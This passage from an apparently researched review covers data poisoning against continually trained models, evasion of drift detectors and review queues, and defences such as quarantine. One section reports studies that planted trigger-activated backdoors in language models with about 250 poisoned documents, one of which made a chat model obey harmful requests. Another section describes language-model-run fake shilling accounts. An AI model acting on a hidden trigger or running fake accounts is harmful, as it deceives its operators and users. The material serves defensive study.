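Most of the attacks succeeded, but many needed a large amount of poison. On artificial signals, the attacker often needed several times as much poison as there was original training data. The researchers also simulated seven attacks on data from a water-treatment testbed, using a simple method that moved the readings step by step towards the target. When the detector processed two readings at a time, all seven attacks succeeded, with 1 to 11 poison samples each. When it processed 30 at a time, one attack failed and the others needed 5 to 39 samples.

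The alarm threshold also mattered. At the default threshold, the attack that failed had needed only one or two samples to succeed. It failed after Kravchik and colleagues halved the threshold, and they could halve it again without causing false alarms on the testbed's data. A threshold that can be lowered without causing false alarms gives the attacker more room to act undetected, with no benefit to the operator.

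Another experiment used two detectors side by side on the artificial signals, one checking 2 readings at a time and the other 22. An alarm from either was enough to stop the attacker. The table shows how many poison samples the attacker needed.

| Detector | Smaller attack | Larger attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 readings only | 5 | 8 |
| 22 readings only | 3 | 5 |
| Both together | 12 | 62 |

The original training set was as long as 10 poison samples, so 62 samples is more than six times as much data.

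In a simulated chemical plant, the control system made attacks harder. It responded to false readings by adjusting valves, which changed other readings and could raise an alarm or shut the plant down too early. All four attacks on the plant eventually succeeded, with 4 to 11 samples each, but only after the researchers had run many simulations and trained two extra models to predict the plant's response. Web pages and product ratings do not react to poisoned data in this way, so most continual learners probably lack this protection.

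### Scattered poison and false concepts

Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two kinds of poisoning in a data stream. Scattered poisoned examples, such as ones with wrong labels, slow the model's adaptation to a real change but do not usually cause a false alarm. A false concept is a group of poisoned examples that agree with one another, as if they came from a new distribution. It can trigger an alarm, and the model can then retrain on it.

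To resist both, they built a detector from a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct examples and their labels. It signals drift when the trend in its reconstruction error changes from one batch to the next. Because the detector must keep learning, poisoned data could corrupt it too. To protect it, training reduces the influence of examples with extreme errors, and a noise model switches off inputs that look corrupted.

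The tests used 12 streams of between 1 million and 9.6 million examples. In one set of tests, the researchers gave 5% to 25% of the examples wrong labels. In another, they inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 examples each. The false concepts did more damage than the wrong labels, although even 100 of them made up only about 2.5% of the shortest stream. With enough false concepts, classifiers that relied on any of the five existing detectors did worse than random guessing. The new detector performed best on every stream against both kinds of attack.

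The next table shows robustness scores averaged over the 12 streams for versions of the new detector with and without its protections. These tests include streams in which only some examples had labels.

| Version of the detector | Wrong labels | False concepts |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Robust training only | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Noise model only | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.70 |

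Robust training helped more against scattered examples, and the noise model helped more against false concepts. The paper defines its score as a relative loss but treats higher values as better, so the scores are better for ranking detectors than for measuring damage.

The detector cannot detect malicious intent. Its design assumes that attacks are brief and make up a small part of the stream, while a real change lasts. A false concept lasting 250 examples fits that assumption, but one that lasted as long as a real change would not. The attacks were also not designed to beat the new detector, since the wrong labels were random and the false concepts came from standard data generators. The results therefore show that a detector can ignore short bursts of false data, which would save reviewers some work, but they do not show how well it would work against an attacker who had studied it.

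### Poison that passes outlier filters

Many filters are designed on the assumption that poisoned examples look unusual. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents attacks designed against five such filters, including Slab, which did best in the online-learning tests described earlier. The other four flagged examples that were far from their class average, far from their nearest neighbours, badly fitted by a trained model, or outside the main patterns in the data.

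With poison equal to 3% of the clean data, the attacks raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%. On film reviews, the error rate rose from 12% to 29%. The filters did stop older attacks that were not designed to evade them, so a filter still helps against attackers who do not expect it.

Attackers can get past a filter that looks at nearest neighbours by placing poisoned examples in a tight cluster, because the filter accepts a poisoned example if others lie close by. Filters based on averages are harder to fool this way, because a small amount of poison barely moves an average. Koh and colleagues attacked these filters by searching for the most harmful examples that still fell within the filter's limits. They also proved that, for the simple classifiers they studied, poison concentrated at a few distinct points can do as much harm as poison spread over many.

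A quarantine with a trusted reference window could fix the first weakness. The filters in these tests based their estimate of normal data on clean and poisoned examples together, so poisoned examples made each other look normal. If the operator measured distance only to checked examples, a remote cluster would stand out however many members it had. The reference window would do little about the second weakness, because the poisoned examples that exploit it stay within limits that the poison has hardly changed.

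Restricting the model does not reliably protect it either. Regularisation, a common training technique that penalises large parameters, limits how much any one example can affect the model. But Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation can make poisoning worse, because the model becomes less able to fit the few poisoned points separately.

The attacker in these experiments was strong, with knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, and the targets were simple linear classifiers. No person looked at the data. Koh and colleagues note that poisoned data can pass a statistical filter and still look odd to a human expert. But if the same filter triggers the quarantine, the expert would never see that data, so it makes sense to send reviewers a random sample of accepted data as well as the flagged items.

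### Fooling a classifier and a review queue together

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested an arrangement much closer to a quarantine. A classifier labels each new file as malware or harmless. A separate drift detector ranks the files by how much they differ from the training data, and analysts examine the top 500. Yang, Lie and Papernot assume that the analysts recognise any malware they examine. A malicious file therefore escapes detection only if the classifier labels it harmless and the drift detector ranks it below the top 500.

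The tests used Windows programs and Android apps. The analysts' 500 files were about 8% of the 6,212 Windows files in the test month, and about 12% of the 4,103 apps in the Android test. The attacker knew a tenth of the original training data and used it to build stand-ins for the operator's models. The attacker could add features to a file but not remove any, because removing parts of a program can break it.

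#### Larger changes could make malware easier to catch

Against the classifier alone, larger changes to the malware generally worked better. For Windows files, the success rate of attacks that used a stand-in for the classifier rose from 78% with the smallest changes to 100% with the largest.

Adding a drift detector called CADE changed the pattern. CADE uses an autoencoder to turn each file into a short list of numbers, so that similar files lie close together, and then measures how far a new file is from the centre of each class. With CADE in place, making already large changes to a file even larger could lower the combined success rate. The added features pushed files across the classifier's boundary, but they also formed combinations that were absent from the autoencoder's training data. The autoencoder therefore placed the files far from the harmless group, and CADE sent them to the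 analysts.

In some Android tests, the attacker's success fell when they changed 100 features instead of 50, then rose again at 200, when they could also choose from a wider set of features.

A second detector, Transcendent, gave different results. It judges a file by its distance from the boundary between the classes, and treats a file deep inside the predicted class as typical. A heavily altered file could be far from both the centre of the harmless class and the boundary, so CADE might flag it while Transcendent let it pass. Transcendent did much worse on Windows files when it used the malware classifier's internal features instead of those of a separate autoencoder. This favours using a drift detector that does not rely on the same features as the model it protects.

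#### More poison could also backfire

In the poisoning tests, analysts checked the labels of the most drifted files, and the operator then retrained the classifier and the drift detector on those files. The attacker used clean-label poisoning, submitting harmless programs that contained a hidden pattern. Models trained on these programs could then treat the same pattern in malware as a sign that the file was harmless.

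This is a serious problem for any quarantine in which reviewers check only labels, because poisoned files enter the training set through the review queue. The experiments tested a bad case, in which every file added to the training set was poisoned.

Poisoning improved the attacker's results against the classifier less than the high success rates suggest, because malware with the largest changes fooled even an unpoisoned classifier almost every time. The effect of poisoning is easier to see with the smallest changes. When the attacker used a stand-in for the classifier, poisoning raised the success rate for these changes from 78% to 86% for Windows files and from 72% to 88% for Android apps.

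With the drift detector included, adding more poison sometimes lowered the combined success rate. An autoencoder must keep different files far enough apart to reconstruct each one. Yang and colleagues explain that the space near the harmless centre became crowded as more poisoned files arrived. The autoencoder then learned to put files with the hidden pattern further out, and malware with the pattern moved out with them.

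The strength of this effect depended on the autoencoder. In one set of Windows tests with a small autoencoder, the malware's average distance from the harmless centre doubled from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder, the distance fell slightly overall, from 0.63 to 0.59. But on Android apps, the distance could grow with the larger autoencoder too.

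An operator can't rely on this side effect, because an attacker can respond by making smaller changes or submitting fewer files. But the attacker can't see the operator's drift detector, and so doesn't know what size of change or number of files would work best. If the attacker tried to find out by trial and error, analysts would see some of the failed attempts.

The fixed review budget creates a further weakness, which the experiments did not test. A file escapes review if at least 500 others look more unusual. During a real shift, many legitimate files may look unusual, so malware that would otherwise have been in the top 500 could escape review. A budget that grows during a shift would reduce this risk, if the operator has enough analysts to review the extra files.

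### Poison too rare to move a distribution

An attacker may need so little poison that the overall distribution hardly changes. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught the models a harmless backdoor, so that they produced gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and behaved normally otherwise.

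About 250 documents were enough for the attack to succeed at every model size, while 100 were not. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

That share is about 600 times smaller than 0.1%, and in the earlier calculation of detection delay, an alarm at 0.1% already came about as late as one raised by chance. A detector that looks for changes in the overall distribution is therefore the wrong tool. A check on individual documents is more likely to work, since pages that end in gibberish look odd by themselves. Souly and colleagues did not try to evade such a check, so their result is more relevant to distribution-level alarms than to document filters.

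Further experiments came closer to continual learning. The researchers took a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and continued training it on a mix of clean and poisoned text. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. Its success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the researchers fine-tuned a finished chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

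A growing supply of clean data does not dilute the danger to a continual learner as much as one might expect. As with backdoor leakage, small amounts of poisoned data can add up over many updates. The total number of poisoned documents that get past review is therefore more useful to track than their share of each batch, although nobody can count them directly.

Later training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers continued this training for at least 1,700 steps, and the rate of decline depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed into the earlier data. Rolling back to a version of the model from before the poisoning is therefore safer than waiting for new data to remove the backdoor.

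The number 250 applies to simple behaviours and should not be read as a general threshold. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that some poison in fine-tuning data survives both filtering and paraphrase, and that its effect depends on its share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples.

### Setting off the alarm on purpose

An attacker can also exploit the quarantine by deliberately triggering the detector, so that the operator holds back useful data or reviewers run out of time. This may be easier than poisoning the model, because the decoy data does not have to look normal or teach the model anything.

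In the earlier base-rate example, reviewers who checked 20 of the 59 held batches at random found about three of the 9.5 poisoned ones. If an attacker adds 100 decoy batches that all raise an alarm, reviewers who still check 20 find about one poisoned batch.

If the system releases unreviewed data by default, about eight poisoned batches enter training instead of six. If it discards unreviewed data, the operator loses about 43 clean batches instead of 33. Holding whole batches makes the attack even easier, because a few conspicuous examples can delay all the clean data that arrived with them.

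A ranked list with a fixed number of places has a similar problem. In the malware scenario, 500 harmless but very strange files could fill the analysts' entire list and leave no room for malware that looked only moderately strange.

Researchers have tested evasion much more than attacks that raise the false-alarm rate, which Rubinstein and colleagues left for future work. Korycki and Krawczyk describe how false drift could waste the time of experts who label data, even if the experts recognise every fake. Their experiments with false concepts show that false alarms can ruin a model that adapts automatically. But the experiments had no quarantine or human reviewers, so they do not show how much useful data a quarantine would delay or how quickly reviewers would fall behind.

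The risk is greatest when a real change is under way. A competitor trying to keep a rival's model out of date could send decoys just after a product launch, when fresh data matter most and the operator already expects alarms. Grouping similar alarms would help, because reviewers could dismiss many decoys with one decision. Reserving part of the review budget for a random sample of held data would also help, because an attacker cannot fill that sample simply by sending the strangest items.

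### How operators can respond

Running several detectors forces the attacker to satisfy more conditions at once. The tests in industrial control support this directly, at least on artificial signals. The malware results suggest choosing detectors that fail in different ways, such as one that measures distance from a class centre and another that measures distance from a boundary. However, adding detectors also increases false alarms. If two independent detectors each flag 5% of clean batches, together they flag almost 10%, which nearly doubles the reviewers' work and makes them easier to overwhelm.

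Limiting how much data each source can contribute addresses both slow poisoning and floods of decoys. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives bounds on how far an attacker with full or limited control of a detector's data can move the detector. A simplified calculation shows why limited control matters. Suppose the detector accepts anything within a distance r of the running average of past data, and the attacker supplies a share ν of the accepted data, always at the edge of the accepted region. Suppose also that clean data stay centred on the original average and that the detector keeps accepting them.

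Each poisoned example pulls the average outwards in proportion to r. Once the average has moved a distance D, each clean example pulls it back in proportion to D. The two forces balance when νr = (1 − ν)D, so

D = rν / (1 − ν).

If the operator limits the attacker to 5% of the data, the attacker can move the average by only about 5% of r, however long the attack lasts. The limit rises to r at 50%, and there is no limit if the attacker supplies all the data.

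An operator choosing the limit needs to know roughly how much poisoned data would be dangerous. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the smallest number of poisoned examples an attacker could expect to succeed with against each of three common types of detector, and compares these estimates with results on standard datasets. A per-source limit works only if one attacker cannot pose as many sources, so it requires checks on new accounts or website ownership. It also offers little protection against a backdoor that needs only 250 documents, unless the limit is very strict.

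Audits of the trained model can catch some poison that data checks miss. Draganov and colleagues asked models direct questions about their preferences and had a second model judge whether something was wrong. The second model flagged openly biased models in 100% of evaluations, but it also flagged an unpoisoned model in 30%. The questions worked much less well when the bias appeared only after a trigger. An audit is therefore a useful last check before release, but passing it is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Because false alarms are common, a failed audit should prompt an investigation of the recent data rather than an automatic rollback.

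## Replays of malware data: how much review is needed

Malware detection offers the best evidence on the review step, because researchers can replay years of real files in the order they appeared. Detectors soon go out of date because software changes constantly and malware authors alter their programs to escape detection.

Reliable labels also arrive late. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, studied files from VirusTotal, a website which runs dozens of antivirus products on submitted files. Of the files with more than one scan, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, and only 0.25% lost that many. *ADAPT* (2025) points out that sandboxes, which analyze suspicious programs by running them in isolation, cannot keep up with the number of files that arrive each day.

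### Replaying the data in order

In a replay, researchers train a detector on the oldest files, test it on the next month's files, update it and move on a month. Many older studies instead mixed files from different dates. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that this mixing, along with unrealistic proportions of malware in the data, had inflated published F1 scores, some as high as 0.99. The F1 score combines the share of flagged files that are malware with the share of malware that the detector flags, and a perfect score is 1. The paper proposed rules against both errors and used them to test three detectors on 129,000 Android apps spanning more than three years.

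A replay can use labels from the future even when all its training files are older than the test files. Miller and colleagues trained a detector on files ordered this way. With labels from scans made many months later, it caught 91% of malware while wrongly flagging 0.5% of harmless files. With the labels available at training time, it caught 72%. Mixing the file dates as well raised the 91% figure by only about one percentage point, so nearly all of the error in this test came from the labels.

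The same data provide a rough estimate of how much slow labelling reduces detection. With 1% of harmless files wrongly flagged, the detector caught 76% of malware when trained on the labels available at the time. It caught 80% if true labels arrived after four weeks, 84% if they arrived after one week, and 92% if they were there from the start. A one-week delay lost half the benefit of immediate true labels. The files entered training at once with provisional labels, so these figures measure the effect of receiving true labels late rather than of holding files back.

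### Rejecting doubtful predictions

Transcend, which Roberto Jordaney and colleagues introduced in 2017, sets a file aside when the detector's prediction about it looks unreliable. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, developed a faster version called Transcendent. It works as follows:

1. The operator keeps some labelled files out of training, for calibration.
2. Each calibration file gets a nonconformity score, which measures how badly it fits its class. With a linear classifier, a file fits worse the closer it lies to the boundary between the classes.
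3. When a new file arrives, the classifier predicts its class, and the method scores the file against that class.
4. The method turns the score into a p-value: p = (calibration files in the class that fit at least as badly) / (all calibration files in the class).
5. If p is below the threshold for that class, the method rejects the prediction and sets the file aside for an analyst to label.

The p-value for the predicted class is the file's credibility. Its confidence is 1 minus the highest p-value for any other class.

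Suppose the classifier labels a new app as malware, and the app lies 0.4 from the boundary. Ten malware apps in the calibration set lie 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.4 from it. Two of them fit the class at least as badly as the new app, so its credibility is 2/10, or 0.2. If the app were harmless, it would be on the wrong side of the boundary by 0.4. If one of 20 harmless calibration apps is at least that far on the wrong side, the p-value for "harmless" is 0.05 and the confidence is 1 − 0.05, or 0.95. With a credibility threshold of 0.25 for malware, the method rejects the prediction despite the high confidence, because the app is very unlike harmless apps but is not typical malware either.

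Unlike the conformal test martingales described earlier, which accumulate evidence about the whole stream, Transcendent judges one file at a time.

The original Transcend retrains the classifier once for every training file, which Barbero and colleagues estimated would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Using a single split into training and calibration files took 11.5 hours. Using ten splits, with the resulting classifiers voting on whether to accept a prediction, took about 36 hours.

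#### Accepted and rejected predictions

Barbero and colleagues trained a classifier on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next 48 months without updating it. They chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 score on accepted predictions while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration data. The table shows average F1 scores over the 48 months.

| Method | All predictions | Accepted | Rejected |
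|---|---|---|---|
| One split | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Ten splits with a vote | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Ten splits, using the classifier's own probabilities | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The p-values separated good predictions from bad ones far better than the classifier's own probabilities did. The rejected share started near 15% and rose each year. Rejections averaged about 26 apps a day, compared with about 20 at a 15% rate, so the overall share was roughly 20%.

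An F1 score of zero on the rejected apps means that the classifier missed all the malware among them. The score ignores harmless apps that the classifier correctly labels harmless, so some rejected apps may have been classified correctly, although the paper claims at one point that all of them were misclassified. Analysts could still spend much of their time on these harmless apps.

These results are more convincing than those of the original Transcend study, which simulated drift by joining two collections of apps. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between that study's training and test malware was 697, compared with an average of 190 in the newer data, so the change was unusually easy to detect.

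#### Ranking by distance

CADE, the distance-based detector described earlier, gives a file a score for each class by comparing the file's distance from that class with the typical distance of the class's training files. The file's final score is the lowest of these, so a file ranks high for review only if it is unusual for every class.

CADE's ranking of apps for labelling can fail when harmless apps greatly outnumber malware. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, found that CADE often placed new malware families close to harmless apps. A linear classifier missed 21.7% of malware when they used CADE's ranking to choose 200 apps a month for labelling, and 14.1% when they chose the apps the classifier was least sure about.

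### How many files need review

Miller and colleagues measured what human reviewers would add to a detector that retrained every week. Their data covered 1.1 million files from two and a half years, or about 1,200 new files a day. With 0.5% of harmless files wrongly flagged, the detector caught:

- 72% of malware without reviewers
- 77% with 10 reviews a day
- 89% with 80 reviews a day

The first 10 daily reviews each raised detection by half a percentage point, and the next 70 by about 0.17 points each. With 80 reviews a day, covering about 7% of new files, detection was already close to the 91% reached when every training file had a mature label, so adding reviewers would have improved it little.

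Which files people review matters too. In this system, a file entered training as harmless if nobody reviewed it and neither the antivirus products nor the model had marked it as malicious. A review could therefore correct a label only by finding malware. Miller and colleagues gave reviewers the files that looked most malicious among those the model would otherwise have accepted. Together with two rules that automatically labelled obvious malware, this caught 17 percentage points more malware than reviewing the most uncertain files, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

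The replays simulated reviewers by using labels from scans at least eight months later as their decisions. When the simulated reviewers recognised only 90% of malware and wrongly labelled 5% of harmless files as malware, detection fell from 89% to 82%. This loss of accuracy therefore reduced detection about as much as losing a large part of the budget would.

#### Monthly labels for Android apps

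Chen and colleagues found that a detector trained on one year of apps fell from an F1 score of 0.99 to 0.76 within six months if nobody updated it. They then let simulated analysts label a fixed number of apps each month. Their method chose apps whose nearest neighbours in the training data had labels that conflicted with each other or with the prediction. The table compares the malware this method missed with the malware a linear classifier missed when analysts labelled the apps that classifier was least sure about.

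| Apps labelled per month | New method, 2013–2018 | Linear classifier, 2013–2018 | New method, 2020–2021 | Linear classifier, 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15.2% | 16.9% | 27.7% | 48.8% |
| 100 | 13.7% | 15.4% | 27.4% | 43.1% |
| 200 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 27.7% | 40.3% |
| 400 | 7.8% | 12.9% | 21.5% | 34.7% |

The new method wrongly flagged between 0.3% and 0.5% of harmless apps throughout. The benefit of extra labels was uneven. On the older apps, the biggest improvement came between 100 and 200 labels a month. On the newer ones, going from 50 to 200 labels brought no improvement, but 400 labels cut the share of malware missed by six percentage points.

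After the first year, this detector trained only on apps that an analyst had labelled. In effect, this is a strict quarantine that holds all new data and releases only what people have reviewed. About 4,000 apps a month arrived in the 2013–2018 test, so the detector stayed useful while discarding 90% to 99% of them. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) similarly reports that when analysts labelled 10% of each batch, most methods of choosing the files performed nearly as well as retraining on the fully labelled batch. Leaving unreviewed data out of training may therefore reduce performance much less than the volume of discarded data suggests.

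The monthly budget doesn't include the labels needed to train the first detector. Chen and colleagues trained theirs on 30,533 labelled apps from 2012, which analysts labelling 50 a month would need about 50 years to produce. In *SEED*, Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) retested Chen and colleagues' method with labels for only 20% of the initial data. Its average score for detecting later malware, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.795 to 0.613 on Windows files and from 0.879 to 0.780 on Android apps. Their own method, which needs fewer initial labels, gained only 0.02 to 0.04 on three datasets when the budget rose from 50 to 250 files a month. For an operator with few labelled files, a larger checked starting set may help more than a larger monthly budget.

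### Whether the gains last

*TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier study, warned that regular retraining does not guarantee steady performance. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) trained ten detectors on apps from 2021 and replayed the next three years, with the last 30 months as the test. Even with 400 new labels a month, every detector lost between 0.8 and 1.6 percentage points of F1 per month.

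The detector from *DRMD* (2025), which learns to classify files, reject predictions and request labels all at once, had the best average F1 score, 43.5% with 400 labels a month. With 50, 100 and 200 labels a month, it scored 33.1%, 36.0% and 40.2%. Each doubling of the budget added about three or four points, with no sign of levelling off by 400. Miller and colleagues saw nearly the full benefit from reviewing 7% of files, but given these results, it isn't safe to plan on the same for other data.

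Most of the errors were also missing from the reviewers' list. The 400 apps that a detector was least sure about made up about 12% of each month's arrivals and contained 17% to 31% of its mistakes, depending on the uncertainty score used, which is better than picking apps at random. CADE's distance score did especially badly. Among the 1% of apps it ranked as most typical, 16.8% of predictions were wrong, compared with about 8% overall. These missed errors are another reason to send reviewers a random sample of accepted items.

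Rejecting doubtful predictions lowered the F1 score of the accepted predictions for nine of the 16 uncertainty scores tested, because it removed correctly detected malware faster than it removed errors. All four versions of Transcendent raised F1, by 6 to 7 percentage points. The best raised it from 38.4% to 45.4%, a far smaller gain than Barbero and colleagues reported. The tests differ in important ways, though, since Herzog and colleagues updated the detectors every month and set the thresholds without using labels.

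Newer malware does not explain the whole decline. The detectors that Herzog and colleagues retested mostly held steady or improved on Chen and colleagues' two datasets. In the 2020–2021 collection, an app counted as malware only if more than 15 antivirus products flagged it, which leaves out many hard cases. In the newer collection, which *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) introduced, two are enough. A review budget that works for clear-cut cases may be much too small for ambiguous ones.

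Researchers can now test this over longer periods. *LAMDA* (2025) provides more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with a gap in 2015. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) found that different kinds of features agree less over time. An operator who held every app on which two kinds of features disagreed could therefore expect the review queue to grow even without an attack.

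### When the queue outgrows the reviewers

A queue becomes unmanageable once more items arrive than people can review. If a items arrive each month, reviewers clear c of them, and a is larger than c, then after t months

backlog = (a − c) × t,

wait for a new item = (a − c) × t / c.

Thresholds that should prevent this can fail. In one of Herzog and colleagues' tests, the threshold aimed to reject 400 apps a month. With CADE's classifier and an ordinary confidence score, it rejected 706 on average, and between 33 and 2,216 in individual months. If reviewers could clear 400 a month and 706 arrived steadily, the queue would develop like this:

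| Months | Backlog | Wait for a new item |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,836 | 4.6 months |
| 12 | 3,672 | 9.2 months |
| 30 | 9,180 | 23 months |

This was the worst case in the test, and most scores rejected fewer than 400 apps a month. A temporary surge is also much less serious than a permanent one. Suppose 26 items normally arrive each day, reviewers can handle 80, and a product launch raises arrivals to 100 a day for 30 days. The backlog peaks at 600 items, and the longest wait is about a week. Once arrivals return to normal, reviewers clear the backlog in 11 days. If the higher rate is permanent, the hold time grows without limit.

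Releasing or discarding items after a maximum hold time stops the wait from growing but does not get more of them reviewed. With 706 arrivals and 400 reviews a month, 43% of items leave the queue unreviewed, whether the limit is two weeks or six months. Only more reviewers, faster reviews or fewer held items can change that share. If reviewers take the oldest items first, nearly everything they approve has already waited for almost the full hold time. Taking the newest first gets the same number of items into training while they are still fresh.

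A large security company receives too many files for people to review one at a time, so it has to review similar files in groups. Miller and colleagues cite a 2014 report that McAfee received more than 300,000 files a day. Holding 15% of them would leave 45,000 a day to review, and a team that reviewed 80 a day would need about 18 months to finish one day's held files. The figure of 80 is uncertain, because Barbero and colleagues treat it as the capacity of an average company and Amalapuram and colleagues treat it as that of one analyst.

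### Limits of recorded data

The malware writers in these recordings were trying to evade the antivirus products of their time, not the detectors and review rules that researchers later tested on their files. The replays therefore show how review performs under ordinary malware evolution. The separate experiments on evading CADE and Transcendent are better evidence about an attacker who expects a review queue.

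Rejecting a prediction also differs from withholding a training example. Barbero and colleagues' classifier never retrained during the main test, so a wrongly accepted file caused only one error. A continual learner could train on that file, which could affect its later predictions. A high F1 score on accepted predictions is therefore weak evidence that the accepted files are safe training data, especially if some are clean-label poison.

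The method in *SEED* comes closer to a real hold because it keeps newly labelled files out of the replay buffer for 1, 3 or 11 months, so that their antivirus labels have time to settle. Amalapuram and colleagues tested it by flipping between 10% and 80% of the labels, and they report that the delay made learning more stable. As with Wikipedia snapshots, waiting helps because other people, in this case antivirus companies, keep making corrections.

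## Attacks through user feedback on recommender and moderation systems

Clicks, ratings and reports depend on what the model has already done, whereas a malware file in a recorded collection stays the same whatever a detector decides about it. A recommender chooses which videos or products people see, people can click only on what they see, and their clicks train the next version of the recommender. An attacker who exploits this feedback loop may need to add fake data only once, because real users then produce more data with the same bias.

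### One campaign over four weeks

Suppose a video site retrains its recommender every week and shows each video 20 times for every click it received the week before. On a typical video, 5% of showings lead to a click. A video with 10 clicks a week therefore gets 200 showings the next week and another 10 clicks, so its exposure stays level. In week 1, an attacker adds 90 fake clicks to such a video and then stops.

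| Week | Showings | Real clicks | Fake clicks | Fake share of all clicks so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 45% |
| 3 | 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 30% |
| 4 | 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 22.5% |

A reviewer who examined the data from week 4 would find only clicks from real people who had chosen to watch the video. Deleting the 90 fake clicks at that point would leave 310 real ones, compared with 40 if the attack had never happened. The attack caused the other 270, but they show no signs of fraud that a detector could flag.

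A quarantine therefore works best before the first retraining. If the site had held back the video's clicks from week 1, reviewers would have had a batch in which nine-tenths of the clicks were fake, and the attacker would have gained no exposure.

The site can clean up later if it has recorded how often it showed each video. Without the fake clicks, the video has 310 clicks from 6,200 showings, the ordinary rate of 5%. A recommender that ranks videos by this rate would stop favouring it, but one that ranks them by total clicks would not.

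The promoted video also has to appeal to people. If only 4% of showings led to a click, the video's exposure would shrink by a fifth each week after the attack, and the attacker would gain about 9,000 extra showings in all.

### Distortion without an attacker

The same loop can distort data even when every click is honest. Suppose a music site offers each visitor one of two equally good songs, picks between them in proportion to their past plays, and every visitor plays the song offered. Each song starts with one play. This process is a Pólya urn. The first song's share of plays eventually settles, and every level between 0% and 100% is equally likely. In one run out of five, one of the songs ends up with more than 90% of the plays because of early luck.

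If an attacker gives the first song two fake plays at the start, its expected long-run share rises from 50% to 75%. If the operator deletes both after 100 real plays, the expected share falls only to about 74.5%. If each song had already had 50 real plays, the two fake plays would have raised the expected share to just 51%.

New items are therefore the easiest to manipulate, and they have the least history for a reviewer to judge by. This is a good reason to hold data on new items first, but a site that held all of it would struggle to learn what people like. To avoid this, the site can show new items to a small random sample of users, regardless of how many clicks the items already have. Clicks from that sample don't depend on earlier clicks, so they can reveal whether an item's early popularity came from fraud or luck.

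### Fake visits on live sites

Some recommenders build lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed" by counting co-visits, which are visits to two items in the same session. In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017), Yang, Gong and Cai tested whether automated visits could change such lists on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. On each site they chose 20 items to promote and 20 to demote.

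On YouTube, one computer made roughly 100,000 fake co-visits over three weeks. Each promoted video appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos on average. Those other videos had more than 600,000 past views in total, which indicates the possible audience rather than how many people saw the promoted video. The effects were smaller on Yelp, where a promoted restaurant appeared in the lists of more than 20 others, and on LinkedIn, where a promoted person appeared in about 15 more lists.

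The fake visits could also remove an item from a list by promoting its rivals. On YouTube, each kind of attack changed more than half of the chosen lists as intended.

YouTube's published formula divided the number of co-visits by the product of the two videos' view counts, so the same number of co-visits counted for more when the videos were less popular. This weakness is similar to the one in the music example. YouTube left the least popular videos out of the lists.

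The attacks needed so few accounts that fake users made up a negligible share of each site's users. On eBay, where visits by registered users counted for much more than anonymous visits, Yang, Gong and Cai used ten accounts. They suggested limiting how many co-visits each registered user can contribute to any pair of items. An attacker would then need many more accounts, which would give the site more chances to notice them.

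The lists changed 24 to 48 hours after the fake visits. This delay did not stop the attacks, and it may reflect how often the sites updated their lists. The researchers also proposed looking for unpopular items that suddenly gain many co-visits, but they could not test this because they lacked the sites' timestamped records. Their results show that the sites' defences at the time let through enough fake visits for the attacks to work. They do not show how well a detector with full access to the data would have done.

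YouTube had also begun using a deep-learning recommender, and Yang, Gong and Cai left open whether their attacks would work against it. More recent studies have tested neural recommenders, but on stored datasets rather than live sites.

### Accounts controlled by language models

Researchers call attacks with fake user profiles "shilling". Lam and Riedl were the first to demonstrate them, according to *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026). Early fake profiles followed simple rules, such as giving the target item the highest rating and other items random ratings around the average. These profiles lack the variety of real ones, which makes them easier to detect. Language models can give each fake user consistent tastes and write reviews to match.

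*LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested such accounts on three collections of Amazon reviews. The language model GPT-4o-mini controlled the fake users, who numbered 5% of the real ones, or about 170 to 3,441 in the book data. The table shows how often the target item appeared in users' top ten recommendations after an attack.

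| Recommender | Products | Best older attack | Language-model accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | Books | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Matrix factorisation | Car products | 3.2% | 6.2% |
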